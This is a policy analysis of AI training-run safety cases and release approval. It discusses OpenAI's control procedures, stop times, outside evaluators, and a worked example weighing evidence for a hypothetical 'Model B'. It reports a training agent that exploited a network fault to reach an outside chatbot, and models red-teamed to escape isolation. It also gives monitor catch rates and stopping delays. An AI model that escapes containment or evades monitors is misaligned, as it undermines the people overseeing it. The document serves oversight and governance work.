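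Training can also be riskier than release. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI gives three reasons for strict controls during training. First, the model has not completed the safety training and reviews that precede release. Second, researchers may run it on a larger scale than customers do. In one case, 10,000 agents worked on a single mathematical problem. Third, agents carry out huge numbers of actions that nobody examines individually.

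#### OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

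*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's report for a Chinese financial news site, describes OpenAI's procedure for approving a training run. The documentation covers how the training shapes the model's behaviour, how the environment contains it and how staff monitor it. A colleague from outside the group that wrote it then looks for weaknesses in the argument and writes a dissenting report, to which the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and each of them can veto the run.

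Under the guidelines, a run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time. The developer must also have a plan for pausing every affected run when someone discovers a problem, such as a new security hole, that could invalidate the safety documentation. Auditors receive enough access to check the claims. OpenAI was still putting these measures into practice when it published the guidelines.

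The Nimrod's safety case failed because nobody had the task of doubting its conclusion. The dissenting report and the individual vetoes address that weakness by giving somebody the task, but the dissenter and the leaders all work for the company that wants to finish the model.

#### Stages, reviews and the time to stop

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into three stages: research in isolated environments, practical work by OpenAI's staff, and use by customers. A model must pass a safety review to enter the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies heavily on isolation and monitoring because it cannot yet fully rely on the model's own behaviour to prevent harm. It now trains frontier models without live internet access. Teams of its strongest models continually try to escape, reach the internet or communicate with agents they are supposed to be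 isolated from. As models gain access to more systems, their behaviour and the surrounding controls become more important.

According to 日本時事新聞, a central control system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. It runs in the computing infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher has not added a stop function to a program.

An incident on 20 September suggests that people take longer than the equipment to stop a run. An agent in training exploited a network fault and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and people began to examine the alert three minutes later. They took about two and a half hours to stop the run. Even the control system's full 35 seconds would have been less than half a per cent of that delay.

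A month earlier, OpenAI had announced a stricter rule that required staff to pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary was false (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026). If the rule covered this run, staff took about five times as long as it allowed. An authority should therefore set a limit on the time from an agent's first forbidden action to its last, and test it with unannounced drills.

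OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent layers of blocking. A stop rule is more credible when the company has already stopped work and accepted the delay.

#### How much a self-assessment is worth

OpenAI wrote the *Preparedness Framework*, which sets its capability thresholds, and its own staff conduct the reviews. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, but the company's leadership may reject its recommendations. A committee of the board oversees these decisions.

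There is also evidence that commercial pressure has affected such decisions. Two employees warned top executives about security months before the July attack, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). Executives told them the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to assess models during training and internal use. The assessments are meant to complement OpenAI's safety cases, and none of the four can refuse permission for a training run. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. In *OpenAI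 Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they lack the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

On 30 November OpenAI proposed that all developers show sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first threshold would concern whether a developer can reliably monitor its model. OpenAI said that it had lost ground to competitors by pausing in September, and that common standards would let companies be cautious without falling behind. This is also a good argument for an outside authority, which could apply the same threshold to everyone.

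### Weighing the evidence for Model B

#### Continuing the training run

Suppose the developer of Model B submits the following evidence. An auditor has confirmed that the isolation software meets its specification and that the training environment has no connection to the internet. Outside experts and Model B itself spent four weeks trying to break out and failed. Monitors caught 196 of 200 planted attempts, and in unannounced drills the staff stopped the run within ten minutes of an agent's first forbidden action.

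Compliance is substantial evidence here because the isolation consists largely of ordinary software and equipment. Model A's service record provides no evidence, since its customers never tested this environment. The monitoring result is useful but limited. At 95 per cent confidence, the monitors could miss nearly one in 20 attempts like the planted ones, and nobody knows how closely those resemble what Model B would do.

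The authority could reasonably let the training continue, but only until the next planned evaluation. The four weeks of attacks tested only the current version, and further training may produce one that is better at escaping. If the experts had broken out, the authority should have treated the escape as ONR treats a fault found by independent checkers. The developer would then have had to find out why its design allowed the escape, search for similar weaknesses and submit to a new round of attacks.

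The authority should refuse approval if there is neither physical disconnection nor a reliable way to stop the run. The remaining evidence is mostly predictions about Model B's behaviour, and nothing would limit the harm if they were wrong.

#### Releasing Model B

Suppose a finished model is being considered for release. Evaluators have given it 30,000 long, unattended tasks without a serious failure, and the developer expects customers to assign it 100,000 such tasks a day. The tests rule out a failure rate above one in 10,000 at 95 per cent confidence, but that rate would still mean ten serious failures a day.

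Compliance cannot close this gap. Even if the authority generously put *p* at 10 per cent, the tests would support only 1,400 further tasks, or about 20 minutes of the planned service. At 90 per cent, which nobody could defend for this model, they would support slightly less than a day. Model A's 180 days cannot close it either, because its users watched it work.

The authority should therefore refuse general release for unattended work, but it could approve a pilot that does not depend on such a low failure rate. Model B would work on copies of a few customers' files, without access to passwords or an open internet connection, and a person would approve any change before it reached the original. Most errors would then be near misses, which the developer could count and investigate.

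To widen the pilot, the developer would have to show that these restrictions had worked, that Model B rarely tried to get around them, and that reviewers had caught nearly all the planted attempts. The authority would also have to decide how many serious failures the benefits of the next stage could justify. If it lets Model B act on original files without asking a person, it removes the safeguard that kept the pilot's errors from doing harm, so the pilot's clean record is weak evidence of what will happen next.
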